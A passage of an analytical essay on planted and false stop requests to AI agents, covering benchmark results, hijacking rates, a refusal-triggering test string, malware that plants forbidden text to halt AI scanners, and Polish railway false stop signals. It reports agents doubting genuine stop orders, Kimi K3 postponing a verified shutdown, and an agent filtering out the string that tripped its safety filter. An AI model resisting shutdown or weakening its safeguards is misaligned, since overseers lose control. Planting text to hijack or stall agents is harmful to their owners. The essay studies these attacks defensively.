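The researchers then planted the emergency-halt request in data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as code files and query results. Stopping is the wrong response because the request is just part of the data. Each model faced 32 planted requests with no signature check available, and the models stopped on 64 of the 224 in total. The table compares this with how often they obeyed genuine requests, also without signatures.

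| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Obeyed genuine requests, all six wordings | Obeyed genuine requests, same wording as planted | Stopped on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.7% | 100% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.3% | 100% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.3% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 77.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 |
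| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check the source of a request face a tradeoff between disobeying genuine stop requests and obeying planted ones. Models that obey more of the genuine requests also tend to stop for more of the planted ones. Only DeepSeek both disobeyed fewer than 10% of the genuine requests and stopped for fewer than 20% of the planted ones.

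I think the trade-off is real but weaker than this suggests. The planted requests used one wording, while the genuine requests they are compared with used six. When we compare only requests with the same wording, Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed every genuine request and stopped on only five planted ones, while Fable 5 ignored 4% of the genuine requests and stopped on one planted one. Fable 5's overall figure is low largely because it ignored the budget warning 70% of the time. Some models can apparently judge whether a request is real by where it appears, even though the genuine requests were also unsigned text, attached to terminal output.

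An agent that is built or trained to discount fake stop requests can also miss real ones. Qwen ignored every planted request, but it also failed to obey 18% of genuine emergency stop orders. An operator who needs the stop button for safety could not accept that. The same operator might tolerate Gemini's tendency to obey fake requests if restarting it took little time and work.

The numbers for individual models are rough. Qwen stopped on none of its 32 planted requests, but a model that stops on 9% of them would do the same about one time in twenty, so the result does not prove that Qwen would never stop. Twenty of the 32 requests were in code files, which leaves very few of any other type. Terminal-Bench records are also easy to recognise as tests. Two AI judges gave them, on average, about a 97% probability of coming from an evaluation, and a model may behave differently on a customer's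 files.

The tests also don't measure how much harm a stop would have done, because the commands never ran and no work was lost. The loss may be small on an ordinary coding task, since the files the agent has already saved will survive. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a live database could do much more harm.

### Doubting a genuine order

The models' explanations help show why it is risky to let an agent decide which stop requests are real. A separate AI system sorted these explanations into categories for the main experiment, in which models could check a request's signature. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for not complying was that the request seemed suspicious, which appeared in 38.6% of non-compliant replies. These were only about 1.4% of all replies, but every request was genuine, and few of the models that doubted a request checked its signature.

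Most of the doubt came from Qwen. It defied 27.5% of the Terminal-Bench requests that mentioned an outage, and suspicion was the usual reason for not complying with that wording. Qwen also defied 21.6% of requests in the first tenth of a record but 2.9% in the last tenth, mainly because it raised fewer doubts about whether the later ones were real. An operator who noticed a problem early would therefore have had more trouble stopping Qwen.

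On Terminal-Bench, Qwen defied 1.8% of requests after a successful check and 28.7% without one. The model chose when to check, so the difference may not be due to checking. It may have checked mostly when it was already likely to obey.

A handful of replies on the two benchmarks blamed an invalid signature, although every check that the software accepted had succeeded. These replies suggest that even an agent without bad goals could mistake a real order for a forgery and dismiss it.

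Signatures don't address the other reasons agents keep working. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after a successful check. Moonshot's Kimi K3 confirmed that one scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it responded to the budget warning by working faster. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with a recorded reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, so not all of the non-compliance was defiance.

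### Taking the decision away from the model

Developers can avoid both problems by having ordinary software check each stop order and carry out those it accepts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out what a harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its commands, must do after accepting a stop. It must start no more commands, send no more requests to the model, withdraw any open requests for the user's permission, and stop the agent's helpers.

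A sentence in a file cannot trigger a stop mechanism built into the harness, because the harness does not act on text in files. The model might still read the sentence and abandon its task, so the harness would also have to treat an unexplained early finish as a fault. But as long as the operator stops the model through the harness, a developer can make the model ignore stop requests in text without making it harder to stop. This would largely remove the trade-off between obeying real stop requests and ignoring fake ones.

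The software route also has faults. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a user who clicks "allow" on an old permission request can trigger a step after the stop. The program can crash as it exits and skip its closing routines. If the stop cancels an open permission request, the model may receive a message that the user denied the request and that the model should not try again. After a restart, the agent might then avoid a step that nobody had forbidden. One of the stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the developers found no cause.

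### Could the same attacker do worse?

An attacker who can write to a file that an agent reads can also plant instructions that try to make the agent do harm, such as leaking private information or running harmful code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking. If hijacking works about as often as a fake stop request, the opposing argument from the first section holds, and the owner should worry more about hijacking than about an unwanted stop.

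Several groups published success rates for hijacking in 2026. The closest match to the planted stop requests is a set of 50 cases in the *LivePI* (2026) benchmark with malicious instructions in local documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's aim in 30% of these cases, but stopped on 81% of the planted stop requests. The hijacking rates for the other four models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% for GLM-5.

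In OpenAI's own tests, instructions hidden in content that agents process succeeded against GPT-5.6-Sol an average of 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports July results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark, which gives attackers up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6-Sol and 2.8% against Fable 5.

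Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports results from a larger version of this benchmark, which tests for irreversible harm such as destroying data, leaking it, or making unintended payments. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5 in 0.6% of single attempts and 6.5% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded against most models from other developers between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts.

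| Model | Stopped on a planted stop request | Followed planted harmful instructions | Source of harmful-action figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 30% | *LivePI* |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 38% | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| Fable 5 | 3% | 0.6% in one attempt | Anthropic |

All three models stopped more often than they did harm, though Fable 5's figure for stopping rests on a single case. The tests differ too much for the exact ratios to be very informative. Stopping takes one reply, while a harmful action may take several steps, any of which can fail. On the other hand, Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had already worked well against a range of models, while the planted stop request was plain and untuned, so a more carefully forged one might stop the models more often.

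One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to stop looks harmless. If so, better training against harm could leave stopping the agent as an attacker's easiest goal. Fable 5's results give some hope that a model can resist both harmful requests and fake stop requests.

Hijacking an agent can do so much more harm than stopping it that the opposing argument can still hold, even though stop attacks succeed more often. An attacker who wants to do the most damage will multiply each attack's chance of success by the damage it would do, and choose the attack with the higher result. On the figures in the table, the attacker would choose to hijack Gemini if a hijacking does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as a stop. The threshold is about five times for Fable 5 and about ten times for GPT-5.6-Sol.

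Those thresholds are easy to pass in coding work. Suppose, with invented figures, that restarting a task costs its owner $50 and a leaked password costs $5,000. A planted stop request would then cost a Gemini user about $41 on average, and a planted instruction to leak the password about $1,500. Making the agent ignore fake stops would save nothing against this attacker, who would have planted the password instruction anyway.

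In a more extreme example, Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, simulated a lunar base where agents ran life support for four crew members and an attacker could add text to the messages the agents had to read. In 35 of the 720 episodes that passed technical checks, the agent switched off life support and kept it off, and the whole crew died. In another 12 episodes, one to three of the crew died. The habitat was stable by default, so an attacker who only stopped the agent would probably have harmed nobody during the simulation.

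We can't infer from these deaths how often real attacks would succeed, because Habdank chose attack texts that worked well, largely against Grok models. Claude models mostly refused. Grok 4.6 kept life support off to the end in all ten episodes of one set, where its instructions were to trust the source of the messages. An attacker with a stolen signing key would have much the same advantage, and could do worse than stop the agent if the agent also accepted other signed orders.

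Hijacking is harder when the attacker has to hide it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 models do harm without leaving any clue in the final reply to the user. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many attempts were presumably experiments by people still looking for an attack that worked, so a practised attacker would succeed more often.

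Attackers can succeed far more often when they can practice and keep trying. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that 87% of its attempts against Fable 5 succeeded without extra safeguards, including some requests that Anthropic's safety filters had passed to an older model. Real attackers seldom get to rehearse on their exact target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Still, Fable 5's single planted stop does not show that it could withstand a determined attacker, because Biyani and colleagues did not test it against one of this kind.

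The opposing argument still doesn't cover pranksters, and anyone can write a sentence telling an agent to stop. One sentence can also reach many agents. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. If a thousand Gemini agents read a file with the planted stop request, and each stop cost $50, about 820 would stop and their owners would lose about $41,000 in total. Ignoring stop requests in files would save nearly all of this, unless the prankster did something worse instead.

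An owner can lose work even when an attack fails. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. They compromised only 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, but the share of tasks it completed still fell from 75.0% without planted instructions to 52.6% with them.

Defences against hijacking may also help with fake stops. Before the model acts on the results of an agent's commands, Anthropic's products can scan them for text that looks like a planted instruction. With these scans, the automated attacker's success rate against Fable 5 fell from 87% to 34%. A scan that looked for any instructions, not only harmful ones, could catch a planted stop request. The operator's real orders would need to arrive by a separate route, or the scan would flag them too.

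## Text that trips an AI model's safety filter and halts its work

An outsider can also halt an AI system with text that sets off its safety filter. Unlike a planted stop request, this works whether or not the model is willing to stop. A safety filter is a separate program that checks a model's input and output and cuts off the reply if it detects something forbidden, such as help with building a weapon. Models also refuse some requests themselves.

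In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) generated harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter block more than 97% of ordinary requests. They also got a version of ChatGPT to refuse 78% of requests by using 20 poisoned training examples. These attacks needed a lot of access, either to the victim's prompts or to the model's training. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that needs much less access, in which someone plants documents that an AI system will look up when it answers a question. In 2026, people halted AI systems with a comment on a public web page, and malware authors tried to do the same with a comment in a file.

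### Claude's test string

In September 2025, Anthropic warned developers in its guide *Handle streaming refusals* that a filter could cut off Claude partway through a reply. The reply would end with a code meaning "refusal" and no explanation, so applications had to handle half-finished sentences and missing messages. Anthropic also published a string of characters that triggered a refusal on demand, so developers could test this without writing a forbidden prompt. Antivirus companies do something similar with EICAR, a harmless file that their products deliberately flag so users can check that a scanner works.

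The string was a weakness because it also worked when a stranger supplied it. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette lists support tickets, wiki pages, program logs and shared chats among the places where an attacker could put it. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers an automated audit in which a model reads a document and then decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before it chooses any checks. The record of the run can look like a normal completion unless the surrounding software treats the refusal as an error.

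The halt also tended to recur. A language model does not retain earlier turns of a conversation, so the application sends it the whole history each time. Once the string was in that history, every later request contained it, and the filter cut off every reply. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the offending turn before continuing. In a chat with several users, one person's message could block replies to everyone until someone edited the history. Deleting the whole history also worked, but it erased anything the agent had recorded only there.

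Some website owners used the string to keep Claude away. *Blocking Claude* describes how Aphyr added it to every page of a blog after receiving a lot of spam written by language models. It worked only with certain page formatting, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one. When it worked, Claude's chat app told the user that safety filters had paused the chat. Another site owner, cerement, suggested protecting a code repository by putting the string in the instruction file Claude reads there. These owners had a fair claim to decide who used their work, but the person whose chat stopped might have been an ordinary reader who wanted a summary.

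### The agent on Wikipedia

In March 2026, an AI agent built on Claude began writing Wikipedia articles under the name TomWikiAssist. Wikipedia bars people from using AI to write articles from scratch. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor put the test string on the agent's talk page, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. A blocked account can usually still edit its own talk page, and within about a week the agent was answering questions there. An editor tried the string again, but it had no effect because the agent's operator had changed the code. The agent then posted a complaint calling the string harassment.

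*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), the agent's own account, treats the episode as an attack. The shutdown was unwanted, since the operator did not intend it. The editors were entitled to keep the agent off Wikipedia and had good reason to do so. But the string had a much broader effect than a block. Whenever a scheduled run fetched the talk page, the string ended the agent's whole session, including any other work in it.

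Finding the cause took twelve hours. The sessions ended without an error message, as they would after a timeout or a code fault. The logs listed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Its operator removed the Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept ending, presumably because the string that triggered the filter was still in the saved history.

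The operator made a small repair, clearing the history and adding code that replaced the string before Claude could read it. The agent then offered a similar filter to the public project that its software came from, in clawtom (2026), *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*. A reviewer found that this version did nothing, because it returned the cleaned text under labels that the surrounding software ignored, and the original text still reached the model. The agent posted a correction the next day. Without the review, anyone who installed the filter would have thought they were protected until the next halt.

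### What such a halt costs

Nobody has published the cost of the Wikipedia halt, but we can estimate it roughly with invented prices. Suppose the agent runs once an hour, each lost run is worth $5, and a technician's time costs $100 an hour. Twelve hours of searching cost $1,200 and twelve lost runs cost $60, for a total of $1,260. If the software had reported the refusal and the page that caused it, the technician might have cleared the history in half an hour, for a total of about $55. On these figures, the software's failure to report the refusal and its cause accounts for nearly all of the cost.

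The argument that attackers could do more damage by hijacking the agent looks weak here. The test string worked almost every time on software that had no defence against it, whereas contestants in the public hijacking competition succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If a hijacking leaks a password worth $5,000, each attempt at that rate costs the owner $25 on average, compared with $1,260 for the halt. A more skilled attacker would have to succeed about a quarter of the time to do as much damage as the string, or just over 1% of the time once the owner knows what to look for and a halt costs $55.

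Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, which removed a convenient test for developers and the website owners' barrier. By November, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer mentioned the string, and refusals came with a category and a short explanation, which should make them quicker to diagnose. But a refusal still arrives as a successful response, so a company that watches only for errors will miss it. Even the results for bulk requests list a refused request as "succeeded". Someone who can provoke a genuine refusal may therefore still be able to stop an agent's work without the company noticing. Olejnik expects this to be less predictable than using the test string, because it depends on the filter's rules and the surrounding text.

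### Malware that makes a scanner refuse

Malware authors are trying to provoke genuine refusals from the AI models that check their code. Many software teams ask a language model to examine a code package before installing it, since models are good at working out what disguised code does. The model receives an instruction to look for malware, followed by the file, and can't reliably tell where the instruction ends and the file begins.

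Early attempts to manipulate AI models through text in malicious code tried to get the models to judge the code safe. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by the security group Cisco Talos, traces these attempts to a 2025 script with a comment telling AI readers that the script only generated prime numbers. The script actually gave an attacker remote control of the computer. At least four other groups or individuals copied the comment into their own scripts.

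A newer method tries to stop an AI scanner before it reaches a verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a June 2026 sample of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program, or worm, that steals developers' passwords. The file began with the kind of text about weapons that models are trained to refuse. The text had no effect when the program ran and served only to make an AI scanner stop before reporting the malicious code. Zscaler compared three versions of the worm and found text aimed at AI scanners in only one, so the worm's creators seem to have added it partway through the campaign.

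At the end of August, the Slovak security company ESET reported a similar comment, meant to stop an AI scanner, in a script used against a target in Ukraine. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script installed a program that downloads more malware. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that has often targeted transport and energy companies, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

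### Workers and guards

When the test string stopped the agent on Wikipedia, its owner lost the agent's output. When planted text stops an agent that screens out threats, such as a malware scanner, the owner may lose far more than its output, because the threat may get through.

Some agents both do useful work and act as guards. A coding agent that reviews other people's changes before they go live suggests improvements and blocks dangerous changes. Frichette gives the example of a customer who puts the test string into their own sessions to stop a compliance bot from checking them. The customer loses a little service but escapes enforcement.

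How much harm a guard's stop does depends mainly on how the surrounding system treats an unfinished check. The guard fails open if the system counts the check as a pass, and fails closed if the system counts it as a failure and holds the item back. Cohen recommends failing closed for malware scanners, with unfinished scans going to a conventional scanner, an isolated test machine or a person. Olejnik would likewise mark an interrupted audit "assessment incomplete".

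These invented figures illustrate how much a company could lose by treating an unfinished AI scan as a pass. Suppose a malicious package would do $500,000 of damage if installed, and planted text stops the scan 35% of the time. With no other defences, each such package costs the company $175,000 on average. Now suppose a person reviews every unfinished scan for $50 and always reaches the right answer, and 100 harmless packages also need review for every malicious one. The reviews cost about $5,000 per malicious package. Even if conventional tools catch 95% of the malware that the AI scanner misses, treating unfinished scans as passes costs $8,750 on average, which is still more than human review. The tools would have to catch about 97% before the reviews cost more than they saved.

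If the guard fails closed, an attacker could plant forbidden text in a harmless package just to hold it up. If 1,000 companies each paid $50 to review the package, the total would be $50,000, and an urgent security fix might reach all of them late. ESET warns of a similar attack that steers AI agents towards steps that need human approval and exploits the delay. Because work has to wait for the guard, stopping it reduces output, as stopping a worker does. For most software, a late package is much better than an infected one, but if the guard checks instructions to a hospital's equipment, holding everything back could hurt someone.

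The distinction between workers and guards also affects the argument that attackers could do worse than stop an agent. Stopping a worker is an alternative to hijacking it, but stopping a guard is often the first step of the worse attack. The damage from stopping a guard, in the formula from the first section, must therefore include everything the guard would have kept out. The next-best attack is to get the malware past the guard another way, such as by persuading it that the malware is safe, which ESET says attackers in the June campaign also tried. Making the scanner immune to forbidden text therefore prevents only the extra damage attackers could do by stopping it rather than using the next-best attack, and would barely hinder an attacker with a convincing enough false excuse.

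### How well the trick works

Cohen's team gave the June file to several models through chat apps, through developer APIs, inside a coding agent and on a local computer. Claude's filter blocked the analysis every time. Google's Gemini identified the malware in its chat app, but a filter blocked its response over the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Alibaba's Qwen read the whole file and reported the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the malicious code correctly before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

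Other tests found weaker effects. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested inert text, including text about weapons, on Claude Opus 4.6. In all seven tests, the model dismissed the text as dead code or an attempted manipulation. Fetterman examined 84 malware samples from four families and found that the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure includes requests for a clean verdict as well as attempts to cause a refusal. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different files and companies keep adjusting their filters. They suggest that an attacker can't rely on the trick without knowing which model the target uses and how the target uses it.

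Malware can also stop a scan without any planted text. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused every time a readable file contained functions that actually behaved like malware, though there were only three runs of each. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis from people defending their own systems. A company that relies on an AI scanner will therefore have unfinished scans even if no attacker tries to cause them.

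The usual reply is that conventional detection still works. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an assessment that fixed rules, checks for disguised code and observation of a program's behaviour all remain effective. Cohen notes that the June package ran a script on installation although it was supposedly just a set of definitions, and no AI is needed to find that suspicious. The planted text is another clue. The model has to be able to read it, so ordinary software can search for it, and a legitimate package seldom has a reason to include it.

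An attack on 8 June supports this reply. Attackers published malicious versions of six widely used biology packages in under a minute. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes. The attackers had uploaded them with an unusual tool, which was an immediate warning sign. The reply works for companies that run several kinds of check, but not for one that has replaced its older tools with a language model.

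There is little evidence that the planted text has caused damage. SC Media reports 473 affected package files in the wider campaign from the start of June, but the worm also spread without the trick, and none of these reports identifies a victim whose AI scanner stopped and let it in. ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt and does not say whether the target in Ukraine used an AI scanner. The lack of known victims is only weakly reassuring, because a scan that ends quietly and counts as a pass leaves little to investigate. I suspect the trick has done little harm so far, mainly because few important systems depend on a single AI scanner.

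### What carries over to an agent that accepts shutdown

Neither case tests whether an agent is willing to be shut down, because a filter that cuts off a reply would stop a stubborn agent just as easily as an indifferent one. We therefore can't attribute these losses to indifference. The cases do show how much damage a sudden halt can do, and that the damage depends heavily on whether anyone notices.

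Indifference could matter before the halt, when an agent can still protect itself. The Wikipedia agent offered other people a filter that would keep the test string from working, and a neutral agent might do the same. If only the official stop signal counts as shutdown, a safety filter's refusal is just another obstacle, like the traffic in the rubbish-collecting robot's way, and the agent could work to avoid it. An agent with Armstrong's corrected scores could also do this if its designers applied the correction only to the official stop button.

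An agent that learns to keep forbidden text away from its safety filter is convenient for an owner troubled by vandals. But the filter is there partly to stop a model that is doing something dangerous, so the agent has weakened a safeguard, even if it leaves its stop button alone. Designers could prevent this by counting refusals as shutdowns, but then the agent would do nothing to avoid a page that it knew would halt it, unless its owner had asked it to.

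Some people want outsiders to be able to stop AI agents this way. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) proposes "external" kill switches, which stop a harmful agent through text it reads, without requiring access to the agent itself. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026) reports on a similar idea, in which defenders stop an AI attacker by raising a subject it is not allowed to discuss. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* says such a switch must bring out corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. Claude's test string worked without that disposition because the filter stopped the agent. But the string worked only until the agent's operator filtered it out, and a criminal would have at least as much reason to do that. Honest owners who haven't prepared for such a switch are the most likely to lose work to it.

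An AI guard that is indifferent to shutdown won't resist an intruder who sends it a genuine stop signal, so whatever it protects must stay closed while it is off. Ordinary software can arrange this by recording every item as unchecked until the guard reports a result. Stopping the guard then delays the owner's work without compromising security, so the guard doesn't need to resist. Items must also stay closed when the guard is merely slow. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that planted text can tie up the models that watch over AI agents, and that harmful actions can get through if the system stops waiting for an answer.

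## False emergency-stop signals on Polish railways, 2023

In August 2023, people in Poland with cheap radios could stop trains but do little else, whereas someone who can plant text in an AI agent's files can often make the agent do worse things than stop.

At about 23:30 on Friday 25 August, somebody began sending the railway's emergency stop signal near the north-western city of Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped, and traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to the Ukrainian transport site CFTS. Between signals, the sender played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over the railway's radios.

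Another signal stopped a freight train in the same region on Saturday evening. On Sunday, signals stopped five trains near Białystok, in the north-east, at about 07:00, and four passenger and three freight trains around noon. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) puts the weekend's total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed, which presumably includes trains stuck behind those that received a signal. On Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions.

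Police arrested two men in a Białystok flat on Sunday afternoon. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that prosecutors charged them over three signals sent that morning, and that one of the men was a serving police officer. The railway attributed the Szczecin signals to "an unknown perpetrator".

### Why anyone could send the signal

The system, called radio-stop, runs on old analogue radios. When a train's radio receives the signal, the train applies its emergency brakes. The signal has no encryption, the radio does not check who sent it, and the instructions for producing it are public. In Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, Yaniv Mallet of the rail security company Cylus says the specification was online so that different companies' equipment could work together. Mallet adds that the designers of many older rail systems did not see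 a stopped train as a concern, and that nobody had planned for someone deliberately stopping many trains.

An open signal is useful in an emergency because a driver who sees a lorry stuck on the line may have seconds to warn other trains, some of them run by other companies. If the signal needed a secret key, a train with an out-of-date key would keep going. Ireneusz Merchel, then the head of the track operator PKP PLK, said in a statement carried by Radio Kraków that radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events. A reader commenting on Hackaday argues that anyone must be able to trigger a safety stop, like the emergency brake in a subway car. But the Hackaday article notes that a person who pulls a brake handle has to be on the train, whereas the sender of a radio signal can be far away and is harder to catch.

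Railway staff check the signal after the trains have stopped. Merchel told Radio Kraków that the traffic controller and the driver immediately ask each other whether the signal came from their area. If it did not, the trains leave within minutes. According to Gizmodo's *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack*, staff did this on the Saturday evening, and the controller then let the freight train continue.

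Under this procedure anybody can stop a train, but only the controller can allow it to move again. The operator of an AI agent could do the same by having the agent halt at any stop signal and requiring proof of identity only from whoever restarts it. Unlike a system of signed stop requests, this would never reject a genuine stop order because of a lost key or a failed check, but it protects less well against someone who keeps sending false signals. The person near Szczecin sent the signal several times, which may be why traffic took two and a half hours to recover.

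### What the stops cost

The weekend's stops injured nobody, and ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs?* calls them nuisance disturbances. On the Tuesday, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, the 25 trains lost an average of seven minutes each, which comes to just under three hours in total. The Szczecin stops were much worse, with a total loss of 50 hours if all 20 trains stood still for the full two and a half hours. Merchel estimates that false signals delay passenger trains by between tens of seconds and a dozen or so minutes, which fits an ordinary incident better than that night in Szczecin.

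Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who runs an association of Polish security chiefs, told Industrial Cyber that PKP PLK records several hundred ordinary incidents a year and that the August signals did not raise the number above its usual level.

Merchel put the cost of replacing the radios at about 200 million złoty, most of which the train companies would have to pay. Invented figures show why the companies were in no hurry. If 500 false signals a year each stopped five trains for seven minutes, and each train carried 200 passengers who valued their time at 50 złoty an hour, the delays would cost about 1,170 złoty per stopped train, or 2.9 million złoty a year. At that rate, the new radios would take nearly 70 years to pay for themselves through shorter delays alone.

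That calculation assumes that false stops are harmless, which Polish authorities dispute. PKP PLK says they do not affect safety, because radio-stop is not connected to the equipment that controls traffic. That is good reason to think a false signal cannot send two trains onto the same track, but it does not rule out injuries from sudden braking. Prosecutors charged the Białystok men with causing imminent danger to traffic. In a later case, Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), said that a man who repeatedly stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław had risked a large-scale catastrophe. The agency did not explain how a stopped train could cause one, and it mentioned no injuries. Neither PKP PLK nor ABW is an ideal judge of the danger, because PKP PLK had an interest in reassuring passengers and ABW had an interest in stressing the importance of its arrest.

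### An attacker who can only stop the system

Piotr Combik, a colleague of Bartosiewicz, told Industrial Cyber that the radio-stop signal cannot change signals or routes or derail a train. It only triggers the brakes of trains up to several kilometres away. The argument that an attacker could usually do something worse therefore fails in this case. The same radio let the sender play music to railway staff and might have let someone mislead them with a false message, but no report describes anyone trying this.

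These people could stop trains only because the signal was open. With a radio like theirs, the next-best attack would have done almost no harm, so by the formula from the first section, a secure signal would have prevented nearly all the harm from the stops.

The stop signal gave attackers little power because the railway had kept it separate from all its other systems. Attackers with deeper access, like those who reached a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017, can do more dangerous things. Even an ordinary intrusion into a transport company's computers can do more lasting harm than the radio signals did. Industrial Cyber reports that the most serious one in Poland in the first eight months of 2023 disabled the city of Olsztyn's traffic control and ticket sales systems for several weeks.

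So even if the stop channel is an attacker's best option, the owner may gain little by closing it. By the same reasoning, a button that can only stop an AI agent would be a good design even if strangers sometimes press it, as long as the agent can restart quickly and does no harm while stopped.

### When delay is the aim

A short delay could still be very useful to an attacker. Poland's railways are the main route for Western military aid to Ukraine, according to The Sun Daily's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains* (2023). Lukasz Olejnik, who also studied Claude's test string, told Wired that a country in that position is a target and that attackers look for the easiest way in. Olejnik estimated that the equipment costs about $30.

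These stops probably had little military value. A seven-minute delay adds about 0.25% to a two-day journey, and none of the reports identifies a military cargo on a stopped train. Szczecin is far from the Ukrainian border, although trains bound for Ukraine do start there. Repeated signals over a long period, or signals timed to delay an urgent delivery, could have had a greater effect.

The sender may have wanted attention instead. Poland was due to hold parliamentary elections on 15 October, and a deputy interior minister, Paweł Szefernaker, described the signals as an attempt to destabilise the country. The Polish security site Niebezpiecznik thought they were pranks and objected to calling them a cyberattack, since the senders had not broken into anything. Both explanations could be right, because different people seem to have sent the signals in different regions. In either case, restarting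 the trains quickly does little to deny the sender attention, because the anthem made international news regardless of how soon the trains moved again.

Frequent false signals could also lead people to stop trusting the real ones. Another Hackaday reader worried that Poland might switch radio-stop off until the new radios arrived, and wondered whether the attackers wanted this. On the invented figures above, switching it off would be a mistake. Obeying every signal costs 2.9 million złoty a year in false stops, so if a collision costs 100 million złoty, obeying is worthwhile if it prevents one collision every 34 years. A driver who ignored signals that sounded like pranks would save a few minutes nearly every time, but might eventually ignore a real signal and hit the lorry.

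The same reasoning supports making an agent indifferent to shutdown when halts cost little and a missed stop could be disastrous. It weakens as each halt costs more. If false stops cost a hundred times as much, obeying them all would be worthwhile only if it prevented about three such collisions a year.

### Sabotage of the track

People who want to do serious damage to a railway can attack the track. In mid-November 2025, an explosion destroyed part of the line between Warsaw and Lublin near Mika station and damaged a freight train. Somebody also fixed a metal brace across the rails near Puławy, on the same route. Nobody was hurt, though either act could have derailed a train. Polish prosecutors accused two Ukrainian men of carrying out the attacks for Russia's Federal Security Service, and the suspects fled to Belarus.

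Derailing a train takes more money and more willing people than sending a false radio signal. PAP's *Ukrainian and Belarusian sentenced in Russian spy case* describes a spy ring whose leader planned to derail a train carrying military equipment and offered $10,000 to anyone who would do it. That is more than 300 times Olejnik's estimate of the radio's cost. Saboteurs also have to go to the track, where somebody may see them.

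A secure stop signal is useful even against a government that can hire saboteurs to do much worse damage. The formula assumes that the attacker must pick one attack, but a $30 radio hardly reduces the budget for explosives, so such a government can do both. When false stops are cheap enough to add to other attacks, securing the signal prevents all the losses from those stops, though it does not prevent the explosions.

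A stop mechanism can be used for sabotage if it stops only part of a system. In February 2026, a Moldovan man crossed into Poland from Belarus and, the next day, boarded a train carrying oil from Szczecin towards Ukraine. He pulled the emergency brakes on three of its 37 wagons. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026), this could have derailed the train, split the tankers and caused a huge explosion. Psychiatrists concluded that the man was insane at the time, and the security agency is still investigating whether someone persuaded him to do it. Radio-stop, by contrast, makes the whole train brake. Teams of AI agents could have a similar problem if an attacker stopped one agent while others kept acting on its unfinished work.

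### What has changed since

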